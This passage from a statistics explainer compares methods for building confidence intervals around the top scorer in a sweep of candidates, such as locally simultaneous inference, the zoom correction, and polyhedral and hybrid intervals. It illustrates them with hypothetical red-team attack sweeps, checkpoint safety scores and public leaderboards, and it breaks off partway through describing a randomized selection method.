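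For the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the margin becomes 40.6 points, which still excludes the weak attacks. The interval runs from 53.5% to 64.9%, so it is 11.4 points long, compared with 13.1 for the Bonferroni version with the same upper end.

### How it performs in simulations

Zrnic and Fithian compared their intervals with full simultaneous, conditional and hybrid intervals. A conditional interval has the stated coverage among only the repetitions in which the same candidate wins, and a hybrid interval combines that approach with a simultaneous correction. They ran 100 trials in each setting, with a target coverage of 90% for all the intervals.

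In the main simulation, the true scores lay on a smooth curve that was highest in the middle. One parameter controlled how sharp the peak was, and another set the range of true scores for ten candidates at 10, 30 or 50 standard errors. Sweeps of 100 and 1,000 candidates extended the same curve downward, so most of the extra candidates had true scores far below the best. The errors were independent and normal.

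The full simultaneous intervals widened as irrelevant candidates were added, while the locally simultaneous intervals hardly changed. The locally simultaneous intervals also narrowed as the scores spread out. Conditional intervals varied greatly from trial to trial and were often very wide when the peak was flat. Hybrid intervals varied less but widened as candidates were added.

In another simulation, with 100 candidates and errors that were not normal, Zrnic and Fithian used distribution-free methods for the two simultaneous approaches and the usual normal approximation for the conditional and hybrid ones. As the peak became flatter, the coverage of the conditional and hybrid intervals fell below 90%, and far below in some settings. The coverage of the conditional methods improved with larger samples. The two simultaneous approaches kept their coverage above 90%, usually well above, and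 the locally simultaneous intervals were consistently narrower than the fully simultaneous ones.

An independent comparison by Perry and colleagues is less favourable to locally simultaneous intervals. They simulated sweeps with independent normal errors in which one candidate could lead and all the others were equally good. For every number of candidates and size of lead they tried, the locally simultaneous intervals were wider on average than the hybrid ones. This fits their general criticism of intervals centred on the winner's inflated score. The SPREAD-OUT interval has the same weakness. If its five leading attacks are equally good and have independent errors, it contains the winner's true score 97.8% of the time, so it is wider than a 95% interval has to be.

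The results don't conflict, because the simulations by Perry and colleagues satisfied the assumptions that hybrid intervals need. Locally simultaneous inference is more attractive when the errors aren't normal or their correlations are unknown.

In their later paper, Zrnic and Fithian applied the method to real leaderboards without assuming anything about how the models' errors were correlated. It gave noticeably narrower intervals than a full correction for the best image classifier on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. It also narrowed the intervals for the strength ratings of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, but made little difference for the chatbots' win rates. The ImageNet result is unsurprising because the test is large. With 50,000 images, 100 models and ν at 1%, the Hoeffding margin is only 4 points.

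### Other selection rules

The margin of 4q is specific to reporting the top scorer. Other selection rules need different margins. To find them, one works out which candidates the rule could have selected if every score had moved by up to 2q.

Suppose a red team reports every attack that scores at least 50%. Zrnic and Fithian call this the file-drawer problem, after the drawer where researchers leave disappointing results. The threshold doesn't depend on the data, so the margin is only 2q, and the plausible set contains every attack within 19.5 points of the threshold. In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, that again leaves five attacks. Each gets an interval of ± 6.5 points, and all five are correct at once with 95% confidence.

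A developer might instead deploy the cheapest checkpoint that scores within 2 points of the best. The developer could then have chosen any checkpoint within 4q plus 2 points of the top score, so the margin for 50 candidates is 40.9 points.

Zrnic and Fithian also cover choices from an infinite list. For example, a developer tuning a classifier that flags harmful requests may choose, from all possible settings of its weights, the one with the lowest average loss on n examples. A Bonferroni correction can't be used here because it divides by the number of candidates, which is infinite. Learning theory instead uses G(F), an upper bound on the expected value of the largest gap between observed and true loss anywhere in the list F. One way to get G(F) is from the list's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise.

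For losses between −1 and 1, the procedure keeps every setting whose observed loss is within

4G(F) + 4√((2/n) ln(1/ν))

of the lowest. If F⁺ is the list of settings it keeps, then with probability at least 1 − α the winner's true loss is at most

observed loss + G(F⁺) + √((2/n) ln(1/(α − ν))).

Only settings that perform nearly as well as the winner affect this limit, however complex the others are. But the margin is even wider than for a finite sweep. With ν at 0.5%, the margin's second term alone is 0.65 for 400 examples and 0.13 for 10,000, so the result is useful mainly for large datasets.

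### What the evaluator has to know

Computing a locally simultaneous interval requires the score of every candidate. A reader who knows only that the best of 50 attacks scored 60% can compute a Bonferroni interval, but can't tell which attacks to exclude from the correction. A team that wants others to be able to check its locally simultaneous interval therefore has to publish all the scores.

The team must also fix its selection rule before seeing the scores and then follow it. Unlike a full simultaneous correction, a locally simultaneous one may fail if someone reports the runner-up instead. Zrnic and Fithian acknowledge this limitation and note that the full correction protects readers better against manipulation they can't see.

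The screening half-width q has to cover the full list, just as a Bonferroni correction does, but overestimating its length does little harm. Counting 50 candidates as 500 raises the normal margin from 38.9 to 44.2 points, which leaves the SPREAD-OUT interval unchanged. A search that creates new candidates in response to earlier scores has no fixed list to count, so it needs a different approach.

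If the candidates' standard errors differ, perhaps because the team tested them on different numbers of items, a single margin no longer works. The evaluator should then express q in standard errors and compute an upper and a lower limit for each candidate by adding 2q times its standard error to its score and subtracting the same amount. A candidate stays in the plausible set if its upper limit is at least as large as the largest lower limit. With equal standard errors, this is the same as the 4q rule.

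## Discounting candidates by how far they trail

Locally simultaneous inference either counts a candidate in full or drops it. The *zoom correction* (Zrnic and Fithian, first posted in November 2024 and published in The Annals of Statistics in 2025) instead assigns each candidate a share of the error allowance that depends on how far it trails. The share is as large as in a Bonferroni correction for a close rival and almost zero for a distant one.

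### The zoom test

The method starts by testing a list of proposed true scores, one for each candidate. A candidate's *gap* is how far its proposed true score falls below the highest one on the list. The test accepts the list if every candidate's observed score is within r of its proposed true score, or within half the candidate's gap if that is larger. The radius r is the smallest value for which the test accepts the correct list in at least 95% of sweeps.

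A candidate with a large gap therefore has a wide acceptance region and uses very little of the 5%, which leaves more for the others and makes r smaller. If all proposed true scores are equal, r is the half-width of a full simultaneous correction. If one candidate is far ahead of all the others, r is close to the uncorrected 1.96 standard errors.

The factor of one half ensures that the wide regions never widen the winner's interval. If a candidate on a list that the test accepts has a gap of more than 2r, its observed score is at most half the gap above its proposed true score. That puts its observed score no higher than the midpoint between its proposed score and the best one. The best candidate's observed score is above that midpoint, because it is at most r below its proposed score. The candidate with the large gap therefore can't have won. So on every accepted list, the winner has a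 gap of 2r or less, and its observed score is within r of its proposed true score.

### From the test to an interval

The evaluator imagines applying the test to every possible list and keeping those it accepts, which statisticians call inverting the test. The accepted lists include the correct one in at least 95% of sweeps. The confidence interval for the winner runs from the lowest to the highest true score that any accepted list gives it. This step is a projection because it keeps only the winner's entry from each list.

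Nobody could try every list of 50 scores, but Zrnic and Fithian prove that one list is enough for each value the winner's true score might take. To check whether 54% is possible in the SPREAD-OUT sweep, build the list as follows:

- The winner's true score is 54%.
- Each rival that scored above 54% also has a true score of 54%. This applies to the four attacks that scored 55 to 58%.
- Each rival that scored below 54% has a true score one third of the way from its observed score to 54%. For the weak attacks, this is 24.7%.

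No other accepted list is more favourable to 54%, because this one puts the rivals as close behind as the test allows, and closer rivals make r larger. A weak attack's gap on this list is 29.3 points, so the test allows its observed score to be up to 14.7 points from its proposed true score, which is exactly how far away it is.

An error of 14.7 points is 5.9 standard errors, so almost all of the allowance is divided among the five leading attacks rather than the weak ones, and r is 6.4 points. The winner's observed score is 60%, so the interval includes a true score of 54%, which is 6 points away, but not 53%, which is 7 points away. The full interval is 60 ± 6.4, or 53.6% to 66.4%.

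If the evaluator knows how the candidates' errors are correlated, they can use simulation to find a smaller r for each list. In each simulated sweep, they set to zero every error no larger than half the candidate's gap, then record the largest error left, ignoring signs. r is the 95th percentile of the recorded values. An evaluator who doesn't know the correlations can instead sum the separate error probabilities, as in a Bonferroni correction, which works under any correlation.

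The 95% coverage is an average over all possible winners. Coverage can fall below 95% among the sweeps that a particular candidate wins, as Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*.

### Why the lower end needs more protection

In the Bonferroni-style version, the half-widths come from two equations. Let S(x) be the probability that one candidate's error is larger than x in either direction, and let D be the distance by which a candidate's observed score trails the winner's. The interval extends down by the r that solves

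0.05 = sum over all candidates of S(max(r, (D − r)/3)),

and up by the r that solves

0.05 = sum over all candidates of S(max(r, (D + r)/3)).

(If the first equation has more than one solution, the largest is the right one.)

The lower end of the interval has to allow for more competitors than the upper end because each end assumes a different true score for the winner. If the winner's true score is well below its observed score, its true lead is smaller than it looks, so more rivals were serious competitors. The reverse holds if its true score is above its observed score. Allowing for more competitors at the lower end suits a score that selection has probably inflated.

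A candidate counts in full at the lower end of the interval if it trails by 4r or less, and at the upper end if it trails by 2r or less. With 50 candidates, the Bonferroni half-width r is 8.2 points, so the lower end stays where a Bonferroni correction puts it unless some rival trails by more than 32.9 points, and the upper end does unless some rival trails by more than 16.5 points.

### The step-down algorithm

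Zrnic and Fithian also give a simpler calculation, which never produces a narrower interval than the exact calculation does. For the lower end, it works as follows.

1. Sort the candidates from the one furthest behind to the winner. Set the remaining allowance, a, to 5% and the number of remaining candidates, k, to 50.
2. Find the half-width r for which S(r) = a/k. This is the Bonferroni half-width for the remaining candidates.
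3. If the furthest remaining candidate trails by 4r or less, stop and report r.
4. Otherwise, remove that candidate and subtract S((D − r)/3) from a. Reduce k by one and return to step 2.

For each candidate removed, step 4 subtracts less than the equal share a/k, because (D − r)/3 is larger than r whenever D is larger than 4r. The rest of that share goes to the remaining candidates, so r shrinks with every removal.

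For the upper end, step 3 uses 2r instead of 4r, and step 4 subtracts S((D + z)/3), where z is the uncorrected half-width of 1.96 standard errors.

In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, r starts at 8.2 points and the furthest attack trails by 50, so the algorithm removes it. This uses up about one part in 40 million. Removing all 45 weak attacks uses up about a millionth, which leaves almost all of the 5% error probability for the five leaders. Each leader gets 1%, which makes r 6.4 points. The furthest of the five trails by only 5 points, so the algorithm stops.

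Now suppose the 45 weak attacks had scored 25% instead of 10%, and so trailed by 35 points. Locally simultaneous inference keeps every candidate within 38.9 points of the leader, so it corrects for all 50 attacks and gives ± 8.2 points. The step-down algorithm uses 1.3 of the 5 percentage points to remove the 45 attacks and leaves 3.7 for the five leaders, so the interval extends 6.7 points down. It extends only 6.4 points up, because removing the weak attacks uses almost none of the 5 percentage points at that end. The resulting interval is 53.3% to 66.4%, compared with 51.8% to 68.2% under locally simultaneous inference. The exact equation would move the lower end to 53.4%.

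In the CROWDED sweep, the weakest checkpoint trails by only 10 points. The zoom correction therefore gives the Bonferroni interval, 51.8% to 68.2%.

### How much the discount is worth

The table shows how the exact zoom correction for the SPREAD-OUT sweep changes with the distance of the 45 weak attacks from the winner. All figures are in percentage points.

| Weak attacks trail by | Locally simultaneous, each way | Zoom, downward | Zoom, upward |
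|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 30 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| 33 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 35 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

When many attacks trail by the same distance, the half-width at the lower end drops suddenly from 8.2 to about 7.0 points as that distance passes 32.9 points. For a lower bound on an attack's success rate, the zoom correction is clearly better than locally simultaneous inference only if the weak attacks trail by about 33 to 39 points. Outside that range, the two methods' lower ends differ by at most about a tenth of a point.

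That last tenth of a point comes from the screening allowance. The zoom correction doesn't require choosing one. If one attack scored 60% and the other 49 each scored 10%, the zoom correction would give ± 4.9 points, the same as with no correction, instead of ± 5.0.

Locally simultaneous inference can do better than the zoom correction when similar checkpoints are tested on the same items. If every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.9, screening on differences removes any candidate that trails the top scorer by more than 10.3 points. A zoom correction that uses the same correlation has a smaller r, but the lower end of its interval still allows for every candidate within 25.9 points of the top scorer.

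The paper also gives no one-sided version of the zoom correction. The correction's lower end for the SPREAD-OUT winner, 53.6%, is a valid lower limit, but locally simultaneous inference reaches 54.1% by putting its final error allowance on one side. The zoom interval's upper end is also higher than necessary, because the winner's ordinary upper limit needs no correction when the standard errors are equal. An evaluator can allocate 2.5% error to that limit and 2.5% to a zoom correction for the lower end, which gives 53.0% to 64.9%. This interval is a point shorter than the plain zoom interval, but half a point longer than the similar combination based on locally simultaneous inference.

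The zoom correction uses the same error bound S to discount weak candidates and to set the final width, so the choice of bound affects both. With Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids the normal approximation, the SPREAD-OUT interval becomes ± 8.1 points. Locally simultaneous inference can use Hoeffding's inequality just to screen candidates and then compute a narrower exact binomial interval.

### Simulations and two leaderboards from 2024

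Zrnic and Fithian simulated sweeps of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, with 90% intervals. Some candidates tied for the highest true score, and the rest trailed by either four or eight times the half-width of a full simultaneous correction. At the smaller distance, locally simultaneous inference often keeps the weak candidates, and the zoom intervals were much narrower than the locally simultaneous ones. They were not wider in any setting.

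The step-down and exact versions gave nearly the same widths when the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the exact version gave narrower intervals because it used the correlation. Hybrid intervals, which need normal errors with a known or estimated correlation, were about as wide as the zoom intervals but grew wider in large sweeps.

Zrnic and Fithian estimated how 21 features of online requests, such as gratitude and hedging, relate to how polite people find the requests. In one version of the analysis, the largest coefficient was far ahead of the others, so the zoom interval was almost the same as the uncorrected one. Locally simultaneous and hybrid intervals were slightly wider because both methods reserve part of the error allowance.

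They also applied the correction to 2024 data from two leaderboards, ImageNet (image classifiers from the TorchVision software library) and Chatbot Arena, with two measures on each. On all four measures, the zoom interval for the winner was much narrower than the Bonferroni interval and also narrower than the locally simultaneous one. For win rates on Chatbot Arena, where locally simultaneous inference had hardly helped, the zoom correction still clearly improved the interval.

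### Which candidate is truly best

A developer choosing a checkpoint may care less about its exact score than about whether another checkpoint is better. With 95% confidence, the truly best candidate is among those that have the highest true score on at least one of the accepted lists. In practice, these are the candidates whose observed scores are within 2r of the winner's, where r is the half-width of the zoom interval at its lower end.

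In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, 2r is 12.9 points, so the set contains the five leading attacks. In the CROWDED sweep, 2r is 16.5 points, and all fifty checkpoints remain.

The sets for the two leaderboards, at 90% confidence, contained the following numbers of models:

| Leaderboard and measure (2024 data) | Zoom correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| TorchVision, first guess correct | 3 | 3 |
| TorchVision, correct label in first five guesses | 3 | 4 |
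| Chatbot Arena, win rate | 6 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, Bradley–Terry score | 1 | 2 |

A Bradley–Terry score measures a model's strength after allowing for the strength of its opponents. The zoom correction identified a version of ChatGPT-4o as the single best model by this score. The six models in the win-rate set include an early version of GPT-3.5, probably because a raw win rate depends on which opponents a model faced. A confidence set can be valid even if few people would use its measure to define "best".

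Newer leaderboards usually don't have a single leader. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), where coding agents compete head to head, the 95% rank intervals of six of the 11 entrants include first place. Which models belong to such a leading group can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that on several leaderboards, removing fewer than 1% of the votes changed which models shared first place. Those votes were chosen to disrupt the rankings most, so the result doesn't measure the random variation that a confidence set allows for.

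The zoom set is often larger than necessary when candidates are evaluated on the same items, because it compares separate scores. Intervals for the differences between candidates make full use of the shared items. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) turns such intervals into sets of possible ranks. If three models are clearly better than another, that model can't rank higher than fourth. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same logic to certify that a model is among the top k.

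Suppose every pair of checkpoints in the CROWDED sweep has a correlation of 0.9, and the 49 rivals' scores are evenly spaced. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,225 pairs gives each difference a margin of 4.6 points. Any checkpoint that trails the winner by more than that can't be the best, which leaves 21 of the 50.

Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, avoid the correction for the number of pairs. They test each candidate in turn as follows:

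1. Split the items into two halves.
2. On one half, find the strongest of the candidate's rivals.
3. On the other half, test whether the candidate is significantly worse than that one rival.
4. Keep the candidate in the set unless it is.

The method compares each candidate with only one rival, using items that weren't used to choose that rival, so an ordinary one-sided test at 5% is enough. In the CROWDED sweep with a correlation of 0.9, a checkpoint drops out if it trails its rival by more than about 2.6 points on the second half. The guarantee is approximate for a finite test, but it improves with more items and doesn't get worse with more candidates. The drawbacks are that each step uses only half the items and that another random split may give a different set.

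Kim and Ramdas distinguish three guarantees that a confidence set can offer when several candidates tie for best. The set can contain at least one of the tied candidates with 95% probability, each of them with 95% probability, or all of them at once with 95% probability. Their main method gives the second guarantee, and the zoom set gives the third. A developer who needs one good checkpoint could accept the first, but a red team that wants to fix every attack tied for strongest needs the third.

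### The highest true score, the top k and runners-up

The zoom interval also covers the highest true score in the sweep, provided the error bound treats all candidates alike. If the test accepts a list of true scores in which another candidate is best, it also accepts the list with that candidate's score and the winner's swapped. The possible values for the highest true score are therefore the same as those for the winner's true score.

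To report the top k candidates, the evaluator measures each candidate's gap from k-th place and runs the lower-end algorithm. The resulting half-width applies in both directions, and all k intervals are correct at once with 95% confidence. In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the weak attacks trail fifth place by 45 points. If the red team publishes the top five attacks, each gets an interval of ± 6.4 points.

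The zoom correction gives a valid interval even if an evaluator chooses the candidate after seeing the scores, for any reason, which locally simultaneous inference does not. For the runner-up in the SPREAD-OUT sweep, which scored 58%, the formula from Zrnic and Fithian gives 49.6% to 64.4%. For one of the weak attacks, it gives 0% to 28.8%, so a team that expects to discuss weak candidates should use a full simultaneous correction.

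The basic method gives every close competitor the same radius, which makes the winner's interval wider than necessary if its score is more precise than the others. Suppose the team had tested the winning attack on 1,600 requests and the others on 400. The winner's standard error would be 1.25 points, but the basic interval would still extend 6.2 points each way because of the other four leaders' larger errors. A variance-adaptive version expresses r in standard errors and replaces half the gap with a share proportional to the candidate's own standard error. The winner's interval would then be about ± 3.2 points. This version takes longer to compute because, for each possible true score of the winner, it also has to search over which candidate is truly best and that candidate's true score.

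## Intervals that condition on which candidate won

The intervals described so far contain the winner's true score in 95% of all sweeps, counted together regardless of which candidate wins. A *conditional interval* has a stronger guarantee. For every candidate that could win, it contains that candidate's true score in at least 95% of the sweeps that candidate wins.

### Two kinds of coverage

Suppose two attacks have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and their observed rates have independent errors with a standard error of 2.5 points. With only two candidates, the winner's ordinary 95% interval contains its true rate in 95% of sweeps, as shown earlier, but that figure is an average over which attack wins. When the stronger attack wins, the interval contains its true rate 95.1% of the time. The weaker attack wins about one sweep in 430, and then the interval contains its true rate only 37%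 of the time, because the attack needed a large lucky error to win.

The 95% that holds over all sweeps is *average coverage*, which statisticians also call marginal or unconditional coverage. *Conditional coverage* requires at least 95% in each case. It implies average coverage, because if every case has at least 95% coverage, the average is also at least 95%. The example shows that average coverage doesn't imply conditional coverage.

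Wider intervals still fail when the true gap between candidates is large enough. For a weak candidate to beat a much stronger one, the errors in their two scores must together make up the whole true gap, and on average each error accounts for about half of it. If the true gap is 20 points, a weak winner's score is typically about 10 points too high, which is more than the Bonferroni half-width of 8.2 points for 50 candidates. Andrews and colleagues plot the two-candidate case, in which the coverage of simultaneous intervals among the weaker candidate's wins falls towards zero as the true gap grows.

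If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent with the same distribution, the two kinds of coverage are equal, because coverage is the same whichever candidate wins. The choice between them matters when a sweep mixes strong and weak candidates.

### Which kind a claim needs

Bakshi and colleagues argue that the choice between a conditional and an average guarantee depends on the question. In their example, a trial selects drug A as the best of several treatments. Someone who asks how well drug A works needs a conditional guarantee, but someone who asks whether the winning treatment's efficacy has changed, whichever treatment it is, may need only an average one. By the same argument, "checkpoint 31 responds safely to at least half of harmful requests" is a claim about a particular checkpoint, so a guarantee that averages over sweeps won by other checkpoints doesn't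 support it.

Andrews and colleagues make a similar distinction between their two applications. They consider conditional coverage natural for a fundraising experiment, because the winner was a specific kind of letter that a charity might send again. The other application is a housing programme that selects the top third of neighbourhoods in each city. They prefer average coverage there because the question is how well the targeting works.

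Average coverage is enough for an organisation that publishes many sweeps and wants at most 5% of its headlines to be wrong. The wrong headlines can still be a concern because they are concentrated among surprising winners, which may attract the most attention. But a method with conditional coverage has to maintain that coverage even for candidates that almost never win, which makes its intervals much longer in ordinary cases.

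### Cutting off the normal curve at the runner-up

The standard conditional interval is the *polyhedral interval*, named for a geometric shape. If each possible set of scores is a point in space, the points at which a given candidate wins form a region with flat sides, one for each rival it has to beat.

When errors are independent and normal, the rivals' scores are uninformative about the winner's error, except that the winner's score had to exceed the highest of them. Given the rivals' observed scores and which candidate won, the winner's score therefore follows a normal curve centred on its true score, with everything below the runner-up's score cut off.

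Let x be the winner's score, c the runner-up's score, s the standard error and μ a proposed true score for the winner. Let Q(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Given that the candidate won, the probability of a score of x or more is

R(μ) = Q((x − μ)/s) / Q((c − μ)/s).

The 95% interval contains every μ for which R(μ) is between 0.025 and 0.975.

In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, x is 60% and c is 58%. If the winner's true rate were 48%, it would score 58% or more about 32 times in a million, and 60% or more about 0.8 times in a million. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.025, so the interval's lower end is 48.0%. The same calculation gives an upper end of 64.8%.

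Of the losing attacks, only the runner-up affects the interval. The other 48 could score 57% or 0%, and there could be 5,000 of them, without changing the interval. But the interval depends heavily on the runner-up's exact score. The table keeps the winner at 60% and varies the runner-up. The estimate is the value of μ for which R(μ) is 0.5, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

| Runner-up's score | Estimate of the winner's true score | Polyhedral interval |
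|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.0% | 55.1% to 64.9% |
| 55% | 59.9% | 54.1% to 64.9% |
| 58% | 58.8% | 48.0% to 64.8% |
| 59% | 56.4% | 36.7% to 64.4% |
| 59.8% | 38.5% | −55% to 62.2% |

When the winner leads by 5 points, or two standard errors, the polyhedral interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. Locally simultaneous inference stops correcting for a rival only when the winner leads it by at least 38.9 points. If 49 rivals all scored between 50% and 55%, the polyhedral interval would start at 54.1%, while the locally simultaneous one would correct for all 50 candidates and start at 51.8%.

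The polyhedral interval is much worse when the winner's lead is narrow. The runner-up in the CROWDED sweep scored 59%, so the lower end is 36.7%, far below the score of any checkpoint. If the runner-up had scored 59.8%, the lower end would be below zero, and the interval would put no limit on how low the true rate might be.

A stronger rival lowers the estimate for the winner because the normal curve falls proportionally faster the further it is from its centre. A candidate whose true score is far below the cut-off rarely gets past it, and when it does, it lands only just above. We would therefore expect a tiny lead from a weak candidate that got very lucky. A tiny lead is also quite common for a strong candidate with a close rival, so it is very imprecise evidence that the winner is weak.

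In the example with true rates of 60% and 50%, the weaker attack wins by about one point on average when it wins. Its polyhedral interval then typically resembles the one in the 59% row of the table. That interval extends low enough to contain the weaker attack's true rate of 50%, but it is just as long when a strong candidate wins by one point.

### Candidates that share items

If the errors are correlated, the cut-off moves. The general formula in Andrews and colleagues becomes simple when all the standard errors are equal and every pair of candidates has the same correlation ρ:

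cut-off = winner's score − lead/(1 − ρ).

The winner's lead therefore counts twice as much at a correlation of 0.5 as it does with independent errors, and ten times as much at 0.9. In the CROWDED sweep, the cut-off is 59% with independent errors, 58% at a correlation of 0.5 and 50% at 0.9. The interval's lower end rises from 36.7% to 48.0% and then to 55.1%, so at 0.9 the correction for selection has almost disappeared.

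This is a large gain for similar checkpoints tested on the same items, but it depends on knowing the correlation. If an evaluator assumed a correlation of 0.9 when the true value was 0.5, the reported lower end would be 7 points too high. A Bonferroni correction is valid for any correlation, so it avoids this error.

### Why the expected length is infinite

When the lead g is small, the lower end is approximately

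c − 3.69 × s²/g,

where 3.69 is the natural logarithm of 40, or 1/0.025. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the interval extends about 23/g points below the runner-up's score. Halving the lead doubles that distance.

The probability that the lead is below some small value is proportional to that value. Leads between 0.5 and 1 point are therefore about twice as common as leads between 0.25 and 0.5, but their intervals are about half as long, so both groups contribute about equally to the average length. Each further halving of the lead adds about the same amount, and there are infinitely many halvings, so the average length is infinite.

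Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove this for any normal variable with a cut-off on at least one side. The expected length is infinite whatever the true score is, even for a candidate that is far better than all the others, although long intervals are very unlikely in that case. They also show that the length the interval exceeds once in 1,000 repetitions is about ten times the length it exceeds once in 100.

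A success rate can't be negative, so an evaluator can cut the interval off at zero. The expected length is then finite, but the lower limit would be 0% in roughly a third of sweeps with 50 equally good candidates, a true rate of 50% and independent errors. On a pass/fail test, two candidates can also tie for first place, and then the calculation fails.

### What conditioning costs in power

In *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, Goeman and Solari (2022) argue against the view, held by some statisticians, that conditioning on the selection is the right framework for this kind of problem. They show that conditioning never increases power, the chance of detecting a real effect, because every conditional method has an unconditional counterpart that applies to the full list of candidates and always detects at least as much. Conditional confidence intervals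 likewise have unconditional counterparts that are never longer.

They call this result trivial, and the proof takes one line. A conditional method also has the average guarantee, so it can serve as its own unconditional replacement. Dropping the conditional requirement leaves room for improvement, but the result doesn't establish how much or how to achieve it. Nor does it imply that a Bonferroni interval is always shorter than a polyhedral one, and the 55% row of the table is a counterexample.

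To see what happens in practice, they compared two tests of whether the winner has any real effect. Each candidate has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the candidate had no effect. The conditional test divides the winner's p-value by the runner-up's, which gives the ratio R from the polyhedral interval, and finds an effect if R is at most 0.05. The unconditional test uses only the winner's p-value, with a stricter threshold of 0.0005 for 100 candidates.

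In the simulation, up to 10 of the 100 candidates had a real effect of three standard errors. The unconditional test detected an effect in the winner more often than the conditional test in every setting. The conditional test lost power as more candidates had real effects, because a second strong candidate makes the winner's lead smaller. It is better only when the winner is far ahead of every other candidate. For example, if all the other p-values were 1, the winner would need a p-value of only 0.05 to pass the conditional test.

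The CROWDED sweep shows the same weakness. Suppose the developer wants to show that the winning checkpoint's true safe-response rate is above 50%. If it were exactly 50%, the probability of scoring 60% or more would be about 0.00003, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001. But the runner-up also did very well. Its p-value is about 0.00016, so the conditional test gives a ratio of 0.20 and finds no significant evidence that the winner's rate is above 50%.

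Goeman and Solari attribute the loss to a conflict between selection and conditioning. Selection picks the candidate with the strongest evidence, but conditioning requires the method to ignore the evidence that led to the selection and to control its errors separately for every possible winner.

### The hybrid interval

Andrews and colleagues designed the *hybrid interval* for evaluators who need only average coverage. It uses a simultaneous interval to limit how far the polyhedral interval can extend. They suggest using a tenth of the error allowance for that limit. For the example sweeps, this works as follows.

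1. Compute a simultaneous interval for the winner at 99.5% instead of 95%. With 50 candidates and independent errors it extends 3.89 standard errors each way, from 50.3% to 69.7%.
2. For each proposed true score μ inside that interval, take the normal curve centred on μ. Cut it off below the runner-up's score, as before, and also cut off everything more than 3.89 standard errors from μ.
3. Find the probability that this curve gives a score of 60% or more. Keep μ if the probability is between 2.26% and 97.74%.
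4. Report the range of values kept.

The 2.26% is half of (5% − 0.5%)/(1 − 0.5%). It is slightly stricter than 2.5% to allow for the 0.5% of sweeps in which the interval from step 1 misses the true score. If the normal model is right, the hybrid interval's average coverage is between 95% and 95.5%, so the interval is only slightly conservative.

| Runner-up's score | Polyhedral interval | Hybrid interval, 50 candidates |
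|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.1% to 64.9% | 55.0% to 65.0% |
| 55% | 54.1% to 64.9% | 53.9% to 65.0% |
| 58% | 48.0% to 64.8% | 50.6% to 64.9% |
| 59% | 36.7% to 64.4% | 50.3% to 64.5% |
| 59.8% | −55% to 62.2% | 50.3% to 62.4% |

The hybrid interval is almost as short as the polyhedral interval when the winner has a clear lead, and it can never extend below 50.3%. In an earlier version of their paper, Andrews and colleagues simulated the choice among 91 rules for assigning people to job training. When all the rules were equally good, the median polyhedral interval was 1.54 times as long as a simultaneous one, and the median hybrid interval was 0.77 times as long. When one rule was far better than the rest, the ratios were 0.63 for the polyhedral interval and 0.65 for the hybrid.

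These comparisons somewhat overstate the hybrid interval's advantage, because they use a simultaneous interval that extends equally far in both directions. In a close contest, the hybrid interval is shorter at the upper end, where a sweep with equal standard errors needs no correction anyway. For the CROWDED winner, the hybrid interval is 14.2 points long and a Bonferroni interval is 16.5, but a Bonferroni interval that corrects only the lower end is 13.1 points long (51.8% to 64.9%). For the SPREAD-OUT winner, the locally simultaneous interval with an uncorrected upper end starts at 53.5%, about 3 points higher than the hybrid interval does. The hybrid interval's advantage is greatest when the winner leads a crowded field by two or three standard errors, because locally simultaneous inference can't drop rivals that close.

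The fundraising experiment shows how the methods behave on real data with a near tie. It compared 37 versions of a letter, including one with no matching offer. The best version raised $1.52 per recipient and the next best $1.51.

| Method | 95% interval for the best letter, in dollars per recipient |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 to 2.20 |
| Simultaneous | 0.40 to 2.63 |
| Polyhedral | −47.66 to 1.42 |
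| Hybrid | 0.19 to 1.47 |

The polyhedral and hybrid intervals lie entirely below the observed $1.52. This happens when the lead is less than about 3% of a standard error, because such a small lead would be unusual if the winner's true score were as high as its observed score. This is a legitimate consequence of the method, but an evaluator would have trouble explaining to readers why the interval excludes the observed score.

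Hybrid intervals don't have conditional coverage. For a candidate that is much weaker than its rivals, coverage among its wins falls towards zero, as it does for simultaneous intervals. This failure may be rare in practice. When Andrews and colleagues resampled the fundraising data 10,000 times, 12 letters each won at least 1% of the time. For one of them, ordinary intervals covered the true value in only 65% of its wins, while hybrid intervals did so in about 97% or more of the wins for each of the 12.

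Both methods need approximately normal errors and a known or estimated covariance matrix, which contains the standard error of every candidate and the correlation between every pair. An evaluator with item-by-item results can estimate this matrix, and Andrews and colleagues prove that using the estimate is valid for large samples. Many safety tests are too small for that result to apply, particularly when failures are rare. The fundraising data had the same problem, with about 20 donors per letter, and the corrected estimates came out somewhat too low. A Bonferroni correction with exact binomial intervals needs neither normal errors nor a covariance matrix.

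### Picking the winner by a weighted lottery

Polyhedral intervals become long because a candidate wins however small its margin over the runner-up, and conditioning on a narrow win leaves very little information. Kivaranovic and Leeb mention a remedy that other statisticians had proposed, adding randomness to the selection. Perry and colleagues used this idea for the narrower alternative in their simulations. They added random noise to every score before picking the winner, then conditioned on the noisy scores.

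Bakshi and colleagues replace picking the highest score with a weighted random draw called the *exponential mechanism*. For a single winner among m candidates, it works as follows.

1. Compute σ, the standard deviation of the observed scores across the candidates.
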